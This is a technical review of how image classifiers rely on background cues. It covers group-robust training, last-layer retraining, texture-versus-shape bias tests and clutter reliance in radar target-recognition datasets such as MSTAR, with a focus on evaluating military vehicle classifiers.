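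| Training | Standard, average | Standard, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| One pass through the images | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |

The strong penalty was 10,000 times the usual one. With either restriction, the network has to make some mistakes on its training images, and the training objective determines which groups they fall in. Standard training concentrates them in the small groups, where they add little to the average loss, while group DRO spreads them across the groups. Regularisation therefore lowers the worst-group accuracy of standard training.

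Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and testing. Under the strong penalty, the smallest group lost 15.4 points and the largest lost 1.0. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training images in the group and C is a constant they chose by trial. The best value, C = 2, adds 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

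After a wider search over settings, Group DRO scored 91.4% on the worst group and 93.5% on average, compared with 63.7% and 97.0% for standard training. Group DRO therefore makes more than twice as many errors when the groups appear in their training proportions. It is the better choice only if those proportions may change, or if mistakes on rare combinations of bird and background matter more than others. A simpler remedy, drawing equally often from each group during training, reached 88.0% on the worst group.

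Group DRO needs a background label for every training image and for the validation images used to choose the penalty and the stopping point, but not once the classifier is in use. The labels can be somewhat inexact. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs where hair colour is the class and gender is the misleading cue, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes. Worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 78.9%, still far above the 37.8% of standard training.

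Wrong class labels do more damage. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that randomly flipping 30% of the Waterbirds training labels reduced Group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 90.6% to 52.2%. Mislabelled images have a high loss, so Group DRO gives more weight to the groups that contain them. Early training is sensitive for a similar reason. In *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026) lost about 4.8 points when they left out a two-pass warm-up with equal group weights.

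### Last-layer retraining

Kirichenko and colleagues found a much cheaper remedy. Most of a network's layers turn an image into a list of numbers called features. The last layer multiplies each feature by a weight for each class and adds up the results. They retrained only this last layer:

1. Train the whole network on all the training images in the standard way, without background labels.
2. Take a smaller set of images with background labels. Keep every image in its smallest group and draw the same number at random from each of the others.
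3. Discard the last layer, freeze the rest, and fit a new last layer on the balanced images, with a penalty that sets the weights of unhelpful features to zero.
4. Do this for ten random balanced draws and average the ten sets of weights.

The balanced images came from the validation set. If waterbirds make up the same share of that set as of the training set, each of the two waterbird groups has about 140 images, which limits each balanced draw to about 560. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%.

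Mital and colleagues' toy formula, which weights a feature by how much its average differs between the classes, helps explain why this works. In the training images, a feature that detects water is present for 95% of waterbirds and 5% of landbirds, a difference of 0.90. In the balanced set it is present for half of each, so the difference and the weight are both zero.

The remedy depends on the frozen layers having learned the bird as well as the water, which they had on this dataset. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network with no mismatched images, its worst-group accuracy was 38.4%, yet it reached 94% on birds against a grey background. They also found that a network's score for a pasted image is close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone, so when the network errs, the mismatched background has outweighed the evidence from the bird.

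Another of their experiments shows a limit of this method. They placed a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or truck and made the vehicle the true class. A new last layer could still recover the vehicle well when the digit matched it in 99% of training images, but not when the digit matched it in every image.

Networks tested on Waterbirds also benefit from pretraining on ImageNet, which contains many photographs of birds. In one comparison that Kirichenko and colleagues report, a pretrained network trained on a balanced subset of Waterbirds reached 89.1% worst-group accuracy. That subset had at most 224 images, because the smallest of the four groups has 56. A network that has never been trained on radar images of trucks may learn less from 224 of them.

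Kirichenko and colleagues also applied the method to ImageNet-9. They froze a network trained on ImageNet and retrained its last layer on a mixture of original and Mixed-Rand images. Accuracy on Mixed-Rand improved, and accuracy on the original images fell only slightly. When Xiao and colleagues trained a whole network on Mixed-Rand alone, accuracy on the original images fell by 13 points.

Last-layer retraining needs background labels only for the balanced set, and only after the main training is over. For a dataset without terrain labels, this means labelling a few hundred images instead of all of them.

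### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still report Waterbirds scores in most new work on the subject. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, and three papers from 2026 give these figures, with worst-group accuracy first and average accuracy in brackets:

| Comparison | Standard training | Group DRO | Last-layer retraining |
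|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, 2025 | 69.1% (84.1%) | 78.6% (88.8%) | not reported |
| Garg and colleagues, 2026 | 63.3% (97.3%) | 90.7% (92.7%) | 92.1% (96.7%) |
| Yadav and colleagues, 2026 | 70.8% (91.6%) | 91.6% (93.4%) | 92.3% (93.3%) |
| Jo and colleagues, 2026 | 62.6% (97.3%) | 90.6% (92.7%) | 90.2% (97.0%) |

Both remedies raise worst-group accuracy by 20 to 30 points in the three 2026 papers. This is about as much as anyone could expect, since Kirichenko and colleagues got 91.9% from a network trained on images with no link between bird and background.

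The rows are not independent, though. Garg and colleagues mark all their figures in this table as taken from earlier papers, and Park and colleagues took theirs from a comparison published in 2023. The 2023 figure for Group DRO is 12 points or more below the others, a much larger difference than the one between the two remedies. How a team tunes a method can therefore matter more than which method it picks. (Jo and colleagues' figure for last-layer retraining is for a version that takes its balanced set from the training images.)

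The averages are even harder to compare unless the weighting is stated. Sagawa and colleagues weight the four group accuracies by each group's share of the training set, which is mostly landbirds on land. The 84.1% that Park and colleagues report for standard training is probably a plain average over the test images, where half of each class has the wrong background.

Some newer methods try to infer the groups without group labels. Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer (2024), in *ExMap*, made a heat map for each validation image showing which pixels influenced the classifier, sorted the maps into clusters, and used each pairing of class and cluster as a group. Retraining the last layer on these groups gave a worst-group accuracy of 92.5%, level with the best methods that use true group labels. Garg and colleagues split the training images by whether a first network classified them correctly,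 which put 82% of landbirds on water in the "hard" branch for landbirds. Their final worst-group accuracy was 88.0%. Both teams still needed the true groups of the test images to measure worst-group accuracy.

### Disagreement between benchmarks

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, examined the 2023 comparison mentioned above and found that the best methods often differ from one benchmark (a dataset and a way of scoring methods on it) to another. Last-layer retraining came first on Waterbirds and second-worst on NICO++, a set of photographs of many kinds of object in different contexts. Methods that scored higher on one of these benchmarks tended to score lower on the other. Scores varied by about the same amount on both (standard deviations of 6.2 and 5.8 points), so the methods had not all bunched together at the top of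 the scale.

Bell and colleagues proposed three conditions for a valid benchmark. The first two are simple. Standard training has to fail on some groups, which they measured by the spread of its accuracy across groups. Different methods also have to get different worst-group scores, or the benchmark cannot rank them. Waterbirds meets both conditions. A benchmark built from ImageNet-9 fails both, because standard training did about equally well on all its groups. (This concerns its use for ranking remedies by worst group, and does not affect the BG-gap.)

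The third condition is that a benchmark should agree most with benchmarks that pose a similar problem. To measure similarity, Bell and colleagues trained one network in the standard way and another with extra weight on small groups, then compared the probabilities that the two give to the correct labels in the worst test group:

K = log [ P(correct labels | reweighted network) / P(correct labels | standard network) ]

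A high K means that countering the spurious correlation helps a great deal, so the correlation must account for much of the task's difficulty. Waterbirds has a K of 1.32 and CelebA 2.39. Each benchmark was then checked to see whether its agreement with the others fell as the difference in K grew.

Waterbirds met this condition best, tied with Citybirds. But Bell and colleagues made Citybirds by replacing the water and land backgrounds in Waterbirds with city and country scenes. Including a near-copy of Waterbirds in the comparison naturally gives it a benchmark of similar K to agree with, so this result is less impressive than it looks.

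The disagreement with NICO++ has a fairly simple explanation in Bell and colleagues' figures. K for NICO++ is −0.47, which means that giving extra weight to small groups made performance on the worst group worse. The difficulty of NICO++ therefore comes mostly from something other than the kind of correlation in Waterbirds, and a method that helps on one may not help on the other. Bell and colleagues do not conclude that Waterbirds is invalid, but their result limits how far a ranking on Waterbirds applies elsewhere.

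The ranking on NICO++ is also less certain than it appears. In Bell and colleagues' own runs, three methods scored 33.33%, 35.56% and 37.78% on the worst group, which match 15/45, 16/45 and 17/45. This suggests that each score was based on only 45 predictions, so each method would be only one correct prediction ahead of the next. The published scores they reanalysed may have the same weakness.

For a new dataset, they recommend calculating its K, finding the valid benchmark with the closest K, and using the method that does best there. They tested this on eight datasets against the usual practice of choosing the method with the best average over all benchmarks. Their approach did better on six of the eight, but the mean gain was only about a third of a point, and on one dataset it did 3.6 points worse. The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. Simple methods also did well in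 the study. Drawing equally from all groups during training, for instance, was one of the few methods that scored consistently high across benchmarks.

Most later papers have tested on several datasets, and their results support the warning. In Park and colleagues' table, two methods that score about 90% on Waterbirds score 78.1% and 72.1% on MetaShift, a set of cats and dogs photographed indoors and outdoors, where standard training scores 82.6%. In Jo and colleagues' table, last-layer retraining matches Group DRO on Waterbirds but scores almost nine points lower on CelebA.

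Yadav and colleagues tested on their own subset of NICO++, so their task differed from Bell and colleagues' task of the same name. Standard training scored 74.9% on that subset, about twice the best score in Bell and colleagues' runs. Last-layer retraining scored 87.3%, well above Group DRO at 76.1%. This result shows that last-layer retraining can work on NICO++ photographs, but it doesn't show that Bell and colleagues' ranking, which it seems to contradict, was wrong.

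For military work, a remedy's score on Waterbirds is therefore only a reason to try it on vehicles. Remedies have to be ranked on vehicle images from the sensor that the system will use.

### A table of class by terrain

The idea of groups carries over to vehicles more easily than the rankings do. It gives an evaluator a table with one row for each vehicle class and one column for each type of terrain. Take the earlier example of 1,000 images of tanks and trucks, with 95% of each class in its usual place:

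| | Firing range | Road |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 475 | 25 |
| Trucks | 25 | 475 |

A test set of 200 images from the same shoot would have about five tanks on the road and five trucks on the range. A network that only recognises the ground would get those ten wrong and the other 190 right, and an evaluator might attribute the ten scattered errors to chance. Sorting the results into the table would show that accuracy is zero in two cells. The test set can be balanced, as Sagawa and colleagues did with theirs, by collecting as many images of tanks on the road as on the range.

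The table also shows what a dataset cannot be used to test. For MSTAR, it has ten rows and little more than one column, so worst-group accuracy is only the accuracy on the hardest vehicle. For the version of ATRNet-STAR that trains on two scenes, it has 40 rows and two columns, but only 51 of the 80 training cells contain images. Remedies that give more weight to small groups cannot help with the 29 empty cells.

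The evaluator has to write down the table before testing. Someone who has already seen the errors can merge woodland with grass so that a weak cell disappears, or keep dividing the images until a small cell fails by chance. The plan should give the classes, the terrain types, the number of test images in each cell and the lowest acceptable score.

Choosing the columns is the hard part, because the table can only reveal reliance on cues that somebody thought to include. Chakraborty and colleagues describe earlier work on pictures of cars with two misleading cues, the background and a nearby object, in which reducing a network's reliance on one increased its reliance on the other. A table divided only by terrain would not show that a network had switched from relying on the ground to relying on the time of day. But each added factor multiplies the number of cells. The DSIAC videos show eight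 classes of vehicle by day and night at three distances, which makes 48 cells before dividing by terrain.

The people who collect the images should record the terrain at the time. Someone labeling the terrain later from radar chips may be unable to tell grass from bare soil.

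## Texture and shape cues in photographs and radar images

A network receives only pixels, without the terrain labels, such as "road" and "woodland", used in a class-by-terrain table. Most terrain appears in an image as texture, a fine pattern that repeats over an area. A person recognises a tank mainly by its shape, that is, its outline and the arrangement of its parts. A network that learns textures more easily than shapes would therefore tend to learn the ground more easily than the vehicle. Researchers have argued since 2018 about whether ordinary networks do learn textures more easily.

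### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which scan an image with small pattern detectors. They used images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat covered in elephant skin:

1. They collected 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 classes (cats, boats, trucks and so on), and 48 pictures of textures, such as fur or rows of bottles.
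2. They kept only pictures that all four of their test networks classified correctly.
3. They combined the pictures by style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the fine patterns of another. This gave 1,280 images.
4. They showed the images to ten people and the four networks, and left out the 80 images whose shape and texture came from the same class.

The score is the share of shape answers among the answers that match either cue:

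shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. ResNet-50 labelled the image of a cat with elephant-skin texture an Indian elephant with 63.9% confidence, and no kind of cat was among its top three answers. When Geirhos and colleagues told another group of people to ignore the shapes and name the textures, many of their answers still named the shape.

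### Retraining on stylised images

Geirhos and colleagues then created Stylized-ImageNet by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting and keeping its label, so texture no longer predicts the class. They retrained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on this set, which raised its shape bias from 22% to 81%, so the same architecture can learn to rely mainly on texture or mainly on shape.

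They used BagNets, networks that can only combine evidence from small patches, to check that the stylised set required shape. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, a BagNet had the right label among its five best guesses for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, but for only 10.0% of the stylised ones. Ordinary ImageNet can therefore be fairly easy for a network that never uses an object's outline.

The network retrained on stylised images alone classified 60.2% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 76.1% for standard training. Training on both sets and then fine-tuning on ordinary photographs raised accuracy to 76.7%. It also raised the score on a separate object-detection task from 70.7 to 75.1, while retraining on stylised images alone did not improve the detection score.

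Style transfer changes the texture of the whole photograph, so the grass behind a dog no longer looks like grass. Training on such images may therefore reduce a classifier's reliance on backgrounds as well as on object texture. Geirhos and colleagues did not measure the effect on background reliance, and stylising leaves the layout of a scene, such as the position of the horizon, largely intact.

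### Texture in the background of the test images

The cue-conflict images have a flaw that matters for background reliance, because style transfer put the texture on the white background as well as on the object (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*). An image that combines an aeroplane's shape with a clock texture, for example, also has clock patterns around the aeroplane.

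The last stage of a ResNet-50 averages its features over a grid of 49 positions. If the aeroplane covers 16 of them, texture evidence is present at all 49 and shape evidence at no more than 16. If every position counted equally for each cue it contained, texture would outweigh shape by about three to one, even in a network with no preference between them.

A control experiment by Geirhos and colleagues themselves is consistent with this objection. When they cut textures to the outline of an object and left the rest of the image white, the networks' texture bias weakened. They warn that these images are harder to interpret because they separate shape from texture less clearly.

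The original score therefore counts some background reliance as texture bias. For vehicles, the two need separate tests, because new camouflage paint changes the vehicle's texture, while a move to another region changes the ground's. An evaluator could change only the vehicle's texture in one set of test images and only the ground's in another.

Burgert and colleagues raise two more objections. The texture pictures also contain colour and recognisable parts (a "chair" texture has pieces of chairs in it). The people in the experiment answered by clicking icons showing the outline of each class, which may have nudged them towards shape.

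### Suppressing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues measured how much accuracy a network loses when one cue is weakened and the others stay, rather than setting cues against each other. They took 800 photographs from the same 16 classes and altered them in four ways. Cutting a photograph into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the pieces disrupts global shape, the overall outline. A 6-by-6 grid also disrupts local shape, such as the form of a wheel. A filter that smooths fine detail but keeps edges weakens texture, and conversion to grey removes colour. Twenty people took the same test, this time clicking on words.

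The figures below are accuracy on the altered images divided by accuracy on the originals:

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXt, a newer CNN | 93.8% | 60.6% | 91.0% | 96.1% |
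| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this reliance.

The columns are hard to compare directly because the alterations differ in strength. Burgert and colleagues measured that the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture in an image, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. Part of the larger loss from shuffling may come from the stronger alteration. They repeated their later experiments with a blur that leaves about 35% of the texture, and the overall pattern held, although the blur also damages shape.

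Shuffling also adds a grid of false edges to the picture. To test how much these edges matter, Burgert and colleagues laid the grid lines alone over unshuffled photographs. With an 8-by-8 grid, the basic ResNet-50 kept 54.0% of its original accuracy when only the lines were added and 6.9% under full shuffling, so the lines explain much of the loss but not all of it.

The same tests gave a different result on aerial photographs. Burgert and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on each of five sets of colour images whose classes are mostly kinds of land, such as farmland or beach. Compared with the networks trained on everyday photographs, these networks lost much more accuracy when texture was weakened and depended less on local shape. Starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet reduced the loss from weakened texture or colour by up to 20%.

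This suggests a risk in pretraining, though it does not show that vehicle classifiers rely on texture, because the correct labels in these sets are types of terrain. A network that has learned to tell farmland from beach begins its training on vehicles with good detectors for the background. Shaya suggests, without having tested it, that pretraining on radar images may teach terrain texture in a similar way.

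### Testing each cue alone

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that many cue-conflict images are hard for people to interpret. When 88 people judged the textures in these images, their agreement had a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

They also criticise the shape-bias formula because a ratio doesn't show how often a network names either the shape or the texture. A network that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one that names them in 80% and 20%. The ratio can also rise while a network gets worse. When Kim and colleagues stored the weights of ResNets with fewer and fewer digits, which engineers do to fit networks onto small computers, accuracy fell but the cue-conflict shape bias rose.

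The measured preference for texture also depends on which labels a network can choose from. With all 1,000 ImageNet labels available, CNNs gave the shape's label for 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture's label for 21%. With only the test's own classes available, the figures were 20% and 30%. Texture's share of the matching answers therefore fell from about 84% to 60%, for the same networks and images.

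The benchmark that Kim and colleagues built instead, REFINED-BIAS, has 6,000 images in 20 classes. People recognise ten of the classes mainly by shape (clocks, hourglasses) and ten mainly by texture (strawberries, brain coral), and each test image shows one cue without the other. The score uses the position r of the correct label when the network ranks all its labels from most to least likely:

sensitivity = average of 1/r over the images

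A correct label scores 1 if the classifier ranks it first, 1/2 if second and 1/100 if hundredth. Texture preference is texture sensitivity divided by the sum of texture and shape sensitivity. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.49 on this measure, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict test.

Almost everything changed between the two tests, including the classes, images, permitted answers and formula, so the drop from 0.77 to 0.49 does not measure an error in the old one. A score near one half is also partly a result of the design, because Kim and colleagues chose half the classes for their shape and half for their texture, and picked both kinds to be recognisable to networks as well as people. The score of 0.49 means that the network handles clean shapes and clean textures about equally well on these classes, but it does not show which cue the network would follow if the two conflicted.

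### How much of the dispute is settled

| Test | Input | What the score measures | Texture result for an ordinary ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | shape of one class, texture of another | which cue wins a disagreement | 77.9% of matching answers follow texture |
| Suppression | a photograph with one cue weakened | how much accuracy survives | keeps 79.5% of its accuracy with texture weakened |
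| REFINED-BIAS | one cue alone | how highly the network ranks the right label | texture preference of 0.49 |

The 2018 and 2025 papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Geirhos and colleagues had already attributed the texture bias to ImageNet rather than to the design of CNNs, and they showed with a retrained ResNet-50 that training could reverse it. Burgert and colleagues agree that the bias is not inherent. Good evidence shows that a network's use of texture depends on its training data and training method, and that the 77.9% figure overstates an ordinary ResNet-50's preference for object texture. The actual strength of that preference is still unsettled.

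None of these tests changes the background while keeping the object the same, so they can't replace the BG-gap. A network with a strong shape bias may still use the shape of a treeline or a road in the background.

### Texture in radar images

Tests of texture and shape cues built for photographs transfer poorly to SAR. Radar images have no colour to remove, and a vehicle usually appears as a cluster of bright points without a clear outline. The arrangement of those points carries the vehicle's shape, but the pattern is fine enough that a smoothing filter would erase it. Clutter adds to the difficulty because it can resemble a vehicle in both brightness and pattern, according to *Learning Object-Centric Representations in SAR Images with Multi-Level Feature Fusion* (2025).

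In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) first divided each MSTAR chip by region rather than by shape and texture. They used outlines computed from 3D models of the vehicles to separate the vehicle, its shadow and the clutter, then measured how much each region contributed to the network's score for the correct class.

Simply deleting a region and recording the drop would be misleading, because the drop depends on which other regions are still there. Li and colleagues used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. It averages what a player adds over every order in which the team could assemble. With three regions, the value for clutter is:

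φ(C) = ⅓[v(C) − v(∅)] + ⅙[v(C,V) − v(V)] + ⅙[v(C,S) − v(S)] + ⅓[v(C,V,S) − v(V,S)]

Here v is the network's score when it receives only the regions in brackets (C for clutter, V for vehicle, S for shadow) and faint random noise replaces the others. The symbol ∅ means the network receives only noise.

Suppose a network gives these scores:

| Regions shown | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| shadow | 1 |
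| clutter | 3 |
| vehicle | 4 |
| clutter and shadow | 5 |
| vehicle and shadow | 6 |
| clutter and vehicle | 9 |
| all three | 12 |

Clutter adds 3 to nothing, 5 to the vehicle, 4 to the shadow and 6 to both together, so its value is 3/3 + 5/6 + 4/6 + 6/3 = 4.5. The same calculation gives 5.5 for the vehicle and 2 for the shadow. The three values add up to the full score of 12, and clutter's share is 37.5%. (Because a value can be negative, Li and colleagues divide each one by the sum of their absolute sizes.)

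They applied this to eight networks, averaging over five training runs:

| Network | Weights (millions) | Clutter | Vehicle | Shadow | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-ConvNet | 0.3 | 35.9% | 44.5% | 19.6% | 95.7% |
| AM-CNN | 2.6 | 27.1% | 53.2% | 19.7% | 97.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 4.0 | 31.0% | 40.8% | 28.2% | 92.8% |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 6.5 | 33.3% | 38.2% | 28.6% | 93.1% |
| MVGGNet | 16.8 | 34.2% | 33.0% | 32.8% | 95.8% |
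| ResNet-34 | 21.3 | 39.4% | 34.5% | 26.1% | 95.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.5 | 37.8% | 36.5% | 25.7% | 98.0% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 27.8 | 49.7% | 27.4% | 23.0% | 98.2% |

Ground clutter contributed between 27% and 50% of the score, and in the four largest networks it contributed more than the vehicle did. The network with the highest test accuracy also relied most on clutter, so an engineer choosing by accuracy would have picked it.

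Li and colleagues also measured whether two regions are worth more together than separately. For clutter and vehicle, this is the average, with and without the shadow, of

v(both) − v(clutter) − v(vehicle) + v(neither)

In the example above, the bonus is 2. Clutter and vehicle had the largest bonus of any pair in seven of the eight networks. The networks therefore combine the ground with the vehicle, which a test that shows the two separately would not detect.

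In A-ConvNet, the clutter share rose early in training, before the network had learned much about the vehicles. For the four classes whose vehicles stood out least from the ground, the vehicle's contribution was negative, meaning that replacing the vehicle with noise raised the score for the correct class.

These shares describe scores, so a 50% share does not mean that half the correct answers depend on the ground. The shares may also be somewhat too high. Replacing a vehicle with noise leaves a vehicle-shaped hole in the clutter, and in ImageNet-9, holes shaped like the missing object helped a network identify it. Some of the share credited to clutter may therefore come from the vehicle's silhouette. Clutter still provides a cue without such a hole, since a network scored 73.3% when Shaya blanked the same large square in every MSTAR chip.

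### Equalising the brightness of the clutter

Li and colleagues suspected that the networks were using the signal-to-clutter ratio (SCR), which compares the average brightness of the vehicle, m_v, with that of the clutter, m_c:

SCR = 20 log₁₀(m_v / m_c)

The ratio of a vehicle's brightness to that of the ground around it is measured in decibels, and 20 decibels means that the vehicle is ten times as bright. In MSTAR this ratio differs from class to class, and the differences are nearly the same in the training and test chips. Some of the differences come from the ground, because grass varies in height, thickness and moisture. But a vehicle that reflects more strongly also has a higher ratio on identical grass. The standard conversion of MSTAR chips to ordinary image files stretches each chip to the same range of brightness, so the grass around a very bright vehicle comes out darker. The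 clutter can therefore carry some real information about the vehicle, but this information would mislead a network once the ground changed.

To remove the cue, they drew a new ratio SCR′ at random between 11 and 14 decibels for each chip, whatever its class, and multiplied every clutter pixel by

α = 10^((SCR − SCR′)/20)

If a chip's vehicle has an average brightness of 120 and its clutter averages 20, the ratio is 15.6 decibels. Lowering the ratio to 12 decibels requires an α of about 1.5, which raises the clutter's average to 30. The vehicle and its shadow don't change. Every clutter pixel is multiplied by the same factor, so the pattern of lighter and darker grains in the grass also stays the same.

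The contribution of clutter fell after this change, so the brightness ratio was one of the cues. But the larger networks still used the clutter, and Li and colleagues conclude that they had memorised its texture. They reached this conclusion by elimination, and the silhouette left by a missing vehicle could explain part of the remaining contribution.

The link to network size is also uncertain. The four largest networks had been pretrained on photographs and the four smallest had not, so size and pretraining changed together. Pretraining probably did not raise the clutter share, though, since Li and colleagues found that it reduced ConvNeXt-Tiny's reliance on clutter and raised its test accuracy from 55% to 98%.

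Li and colleagues present their result as a radar version of the texture bias in photographs. Their experiment does not depend on that bias being real, and it concerns a different texture, that of the ground. Engineers can reduce the background cue by evening out the brightness of the clutter, but the texture remains unless they replace the clutter itself.

### Adding shape information when images are few

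Shape is an attractive cue when photographs are scarce, because engineers can often get it from a 3D model of the vehicle, which has no background. Basu, Dey and colleagues tried this for the US Army in *Integrating shape- and CNN-based features for zero-shot and low-shot learning* (2024), using five vehicles: the Abrams tank, the Bradley and Stryker armoured vehicles, the mine-resistant MRAP and the HMMWV (Humvee).

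Basu and colleagues described each vehicle's outline with a shape context, which places points along the outline and records, for each point, how many of the others lie in each direction and at each distance. This description contains nothing about paint, grass or sky. They compressed it together with features from a CNN and trained a classifier on the combination. They then compared this classifier with the CNN alone on images in which software had hidden, distorted, recoloured or camouflaged up to 75% of the vehicle.

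The benefit of adding shape depended on the CNN. With ResNet-50, adding shape raised accuracy by 10 to 12 points for most kinds of damage at the 50% level, and by 36 to 64 points when horizontal bands of colour covered 75% of the image. With Inception-V3 it helped against only one kind of damage, and with VGG-16 it did not help. Adding shape also lowered ResNet-50's accuracy in some cases. When distortion bent the outlines of Abrams tanks, the combined classifier mistook some of them for Bradleys, and when the ground hid 75% of an MRAP, it confused the MRAP with the similarly boxy HMMWV. Shape helps against paint and camouflage, which do not change the outline, but it can hurt when the outline is damaged.

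The study by Basu and colleagues is weak evidence about small datasets. They trained on 80% of about 26,000 images from the internet, which is nearly six times as many images as in the standard MSTAR training set, and did not test whether shape mattered more with fewer images. The outlines came from another network, which they had trained on 100 clean pictures of unobstructed vehicles, and it may draw poor outlines when a vehicle is under a net.

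The experiment did not test background reliance either. The training and test images came from the same collection, and the combined classifier still received the CNN's features, which include the background. Adding a shape cue does not remove the background cue. In the earlier example of tanks and trucks, where the background was right 95% of the time, raising the shape cue's accuracy from 90% to 97% would increase its weight from 2.20 to 3.48, above the background's 2.94, and the network would follow the shape cue when the two disagreed. At 93% accuracy, the shape cue would still have less weight than the background.

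A useful experiment would train with, say, 50, 200 and 1,000 images per class, with and without the shape description, and test on terrain absent from the training images. For radar it would also need a different source of outlines. The vehicle's shadow is the best candidate, and Shaya cites earlier work in which networks identified 77.0% of MSTAR vehicles from the shadow alone. But a shadow's outline changes with the angle of the radar and the slope of the ground.

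## Background and vehicle removal tests on radar images

Two of the ImageNet-9 tests require no pasting, because one blanks out the object and the other blanks out everything else. Shaya made both kinds of image from radar chips and measured how well networks could still classify the vehicle.

By Shaya's account, Schumacher and Rosenbach in 2004 and Schumacher and Schiller in 2005 showed that several recognition methods scored well on MSTAR by using background clutter that was the same in the training and test images. In 2018 Heiligers and Huizing found that a network with 97.6% accuracy relied on clutter for six of the ten vehicles, and a network that Zhou and colleagues trained on clutter alone scored over 40%. All of these studies used MSTAR, so they did not show whether a newer dataset with more scenes would have the same problem.

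### Four versions of each chip

Shaya centred a square on the vehicle in each chip of 128 by 128 pixels and compared four inputs:

| Input | What the network receives |
|---|---|
| Full | the whole chip |
| Background only | the chip with the square set to zero |
| Target only | the square, with everything outside it set to zero |
| Mask position only | a map of which pixels the background-only input leaves visible, with no radar image |

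The square is the same size for every chip in a test, so unlike the blanked rectangles in ImageNet-9, it does not reveal the vehicle's size. In ATRNet-STAR the vehicles are off-centre, and the square's position varies with theirs. The mask-position input tests whether a vehicle's position in the chip is enough to predict its class.

Shaya trained a separate ConvNeXt-Small, a modern CNN pretrained on ImageNet, for each type of input and masked the training and test chips in the same way. Shaya trained each network three times with different seeds (numbers that fix the random choices in training) and averaged the results. Before training, Shaya stretched the contrast of each chip using only its visible pixels, so that the brightness of a removed vehicle could not affect the remaining clutter.

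| Test accuracy | Full | Background only | Target only | Mask position only | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | not needed | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, same scenes | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 5.2% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 5.2% | 2.5% |

On MSTAR, the background-only network identified the vehicle correctly nearly three-quarters of the time from a 16-pixel-wide frame around a blank 96-by-96 square. With a 64-by-64 square it scored 74.9%, so most of the class information lies well away from the vehicle. A small CNN without pretraining scored 39.9% from an eight-pixel-wide frame.

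Some of that frame may be shadow. A vehicle 2.5 metres tall, seen at 15 degrees, casts a shadow about 9 metres long (2.5 / tan 15°), or about 31 pixels if a pixel covers 0.3 metres. MSTAR vehicles are about 40 pixels across, so the shadow could reach about 50 pixels from the centre, just past the edge of the larger square at 48. But the larger square hides nearly all the shadow that the smaller one leaves visible, and accuracy fell by only 1.6 points. Shadows therefore probably explain little of the result.

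### Why 71% of the score is not 71% of the decision

Chance differs between the datasets, so a fair comparison divides the background-only score above chance by the full score above chance:

share = (background-only accuracy − chance) / (full accuracy − chance)

This gives 71% for MSTAR, 69% for ATRNet-STAR on the same scenes and 22% on new scenes. The first figure does not mean that the background accounts for 71% of MSTAR recognition, because the same calculation for target-only input gives 99%, and the two figures add up to 170%. On new scenes, the target-only figure alone is 139%.

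The shares can exceed 100% because each network learned from its own masked images. The target-only network scored 98.5% on MSTAR, so a network trained on full chips could reach almost its whole score without using the frame. As with ImageNet-9, the background-only figure measures how much information the background contains, and a separate test is needed to measure how much of it an ordinary network uses.

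In *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, Belloni, Aouf and colleagues trained a CNN on whole MSTAR chips, froze it, and then blacked out the vehicle, shadow or clutter in the test chips, using outlines computed from 3D models.

| Visible regions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| all three | 98% |
| vehicle and clutter | 65% |
| vehicle and shadow | 33% |
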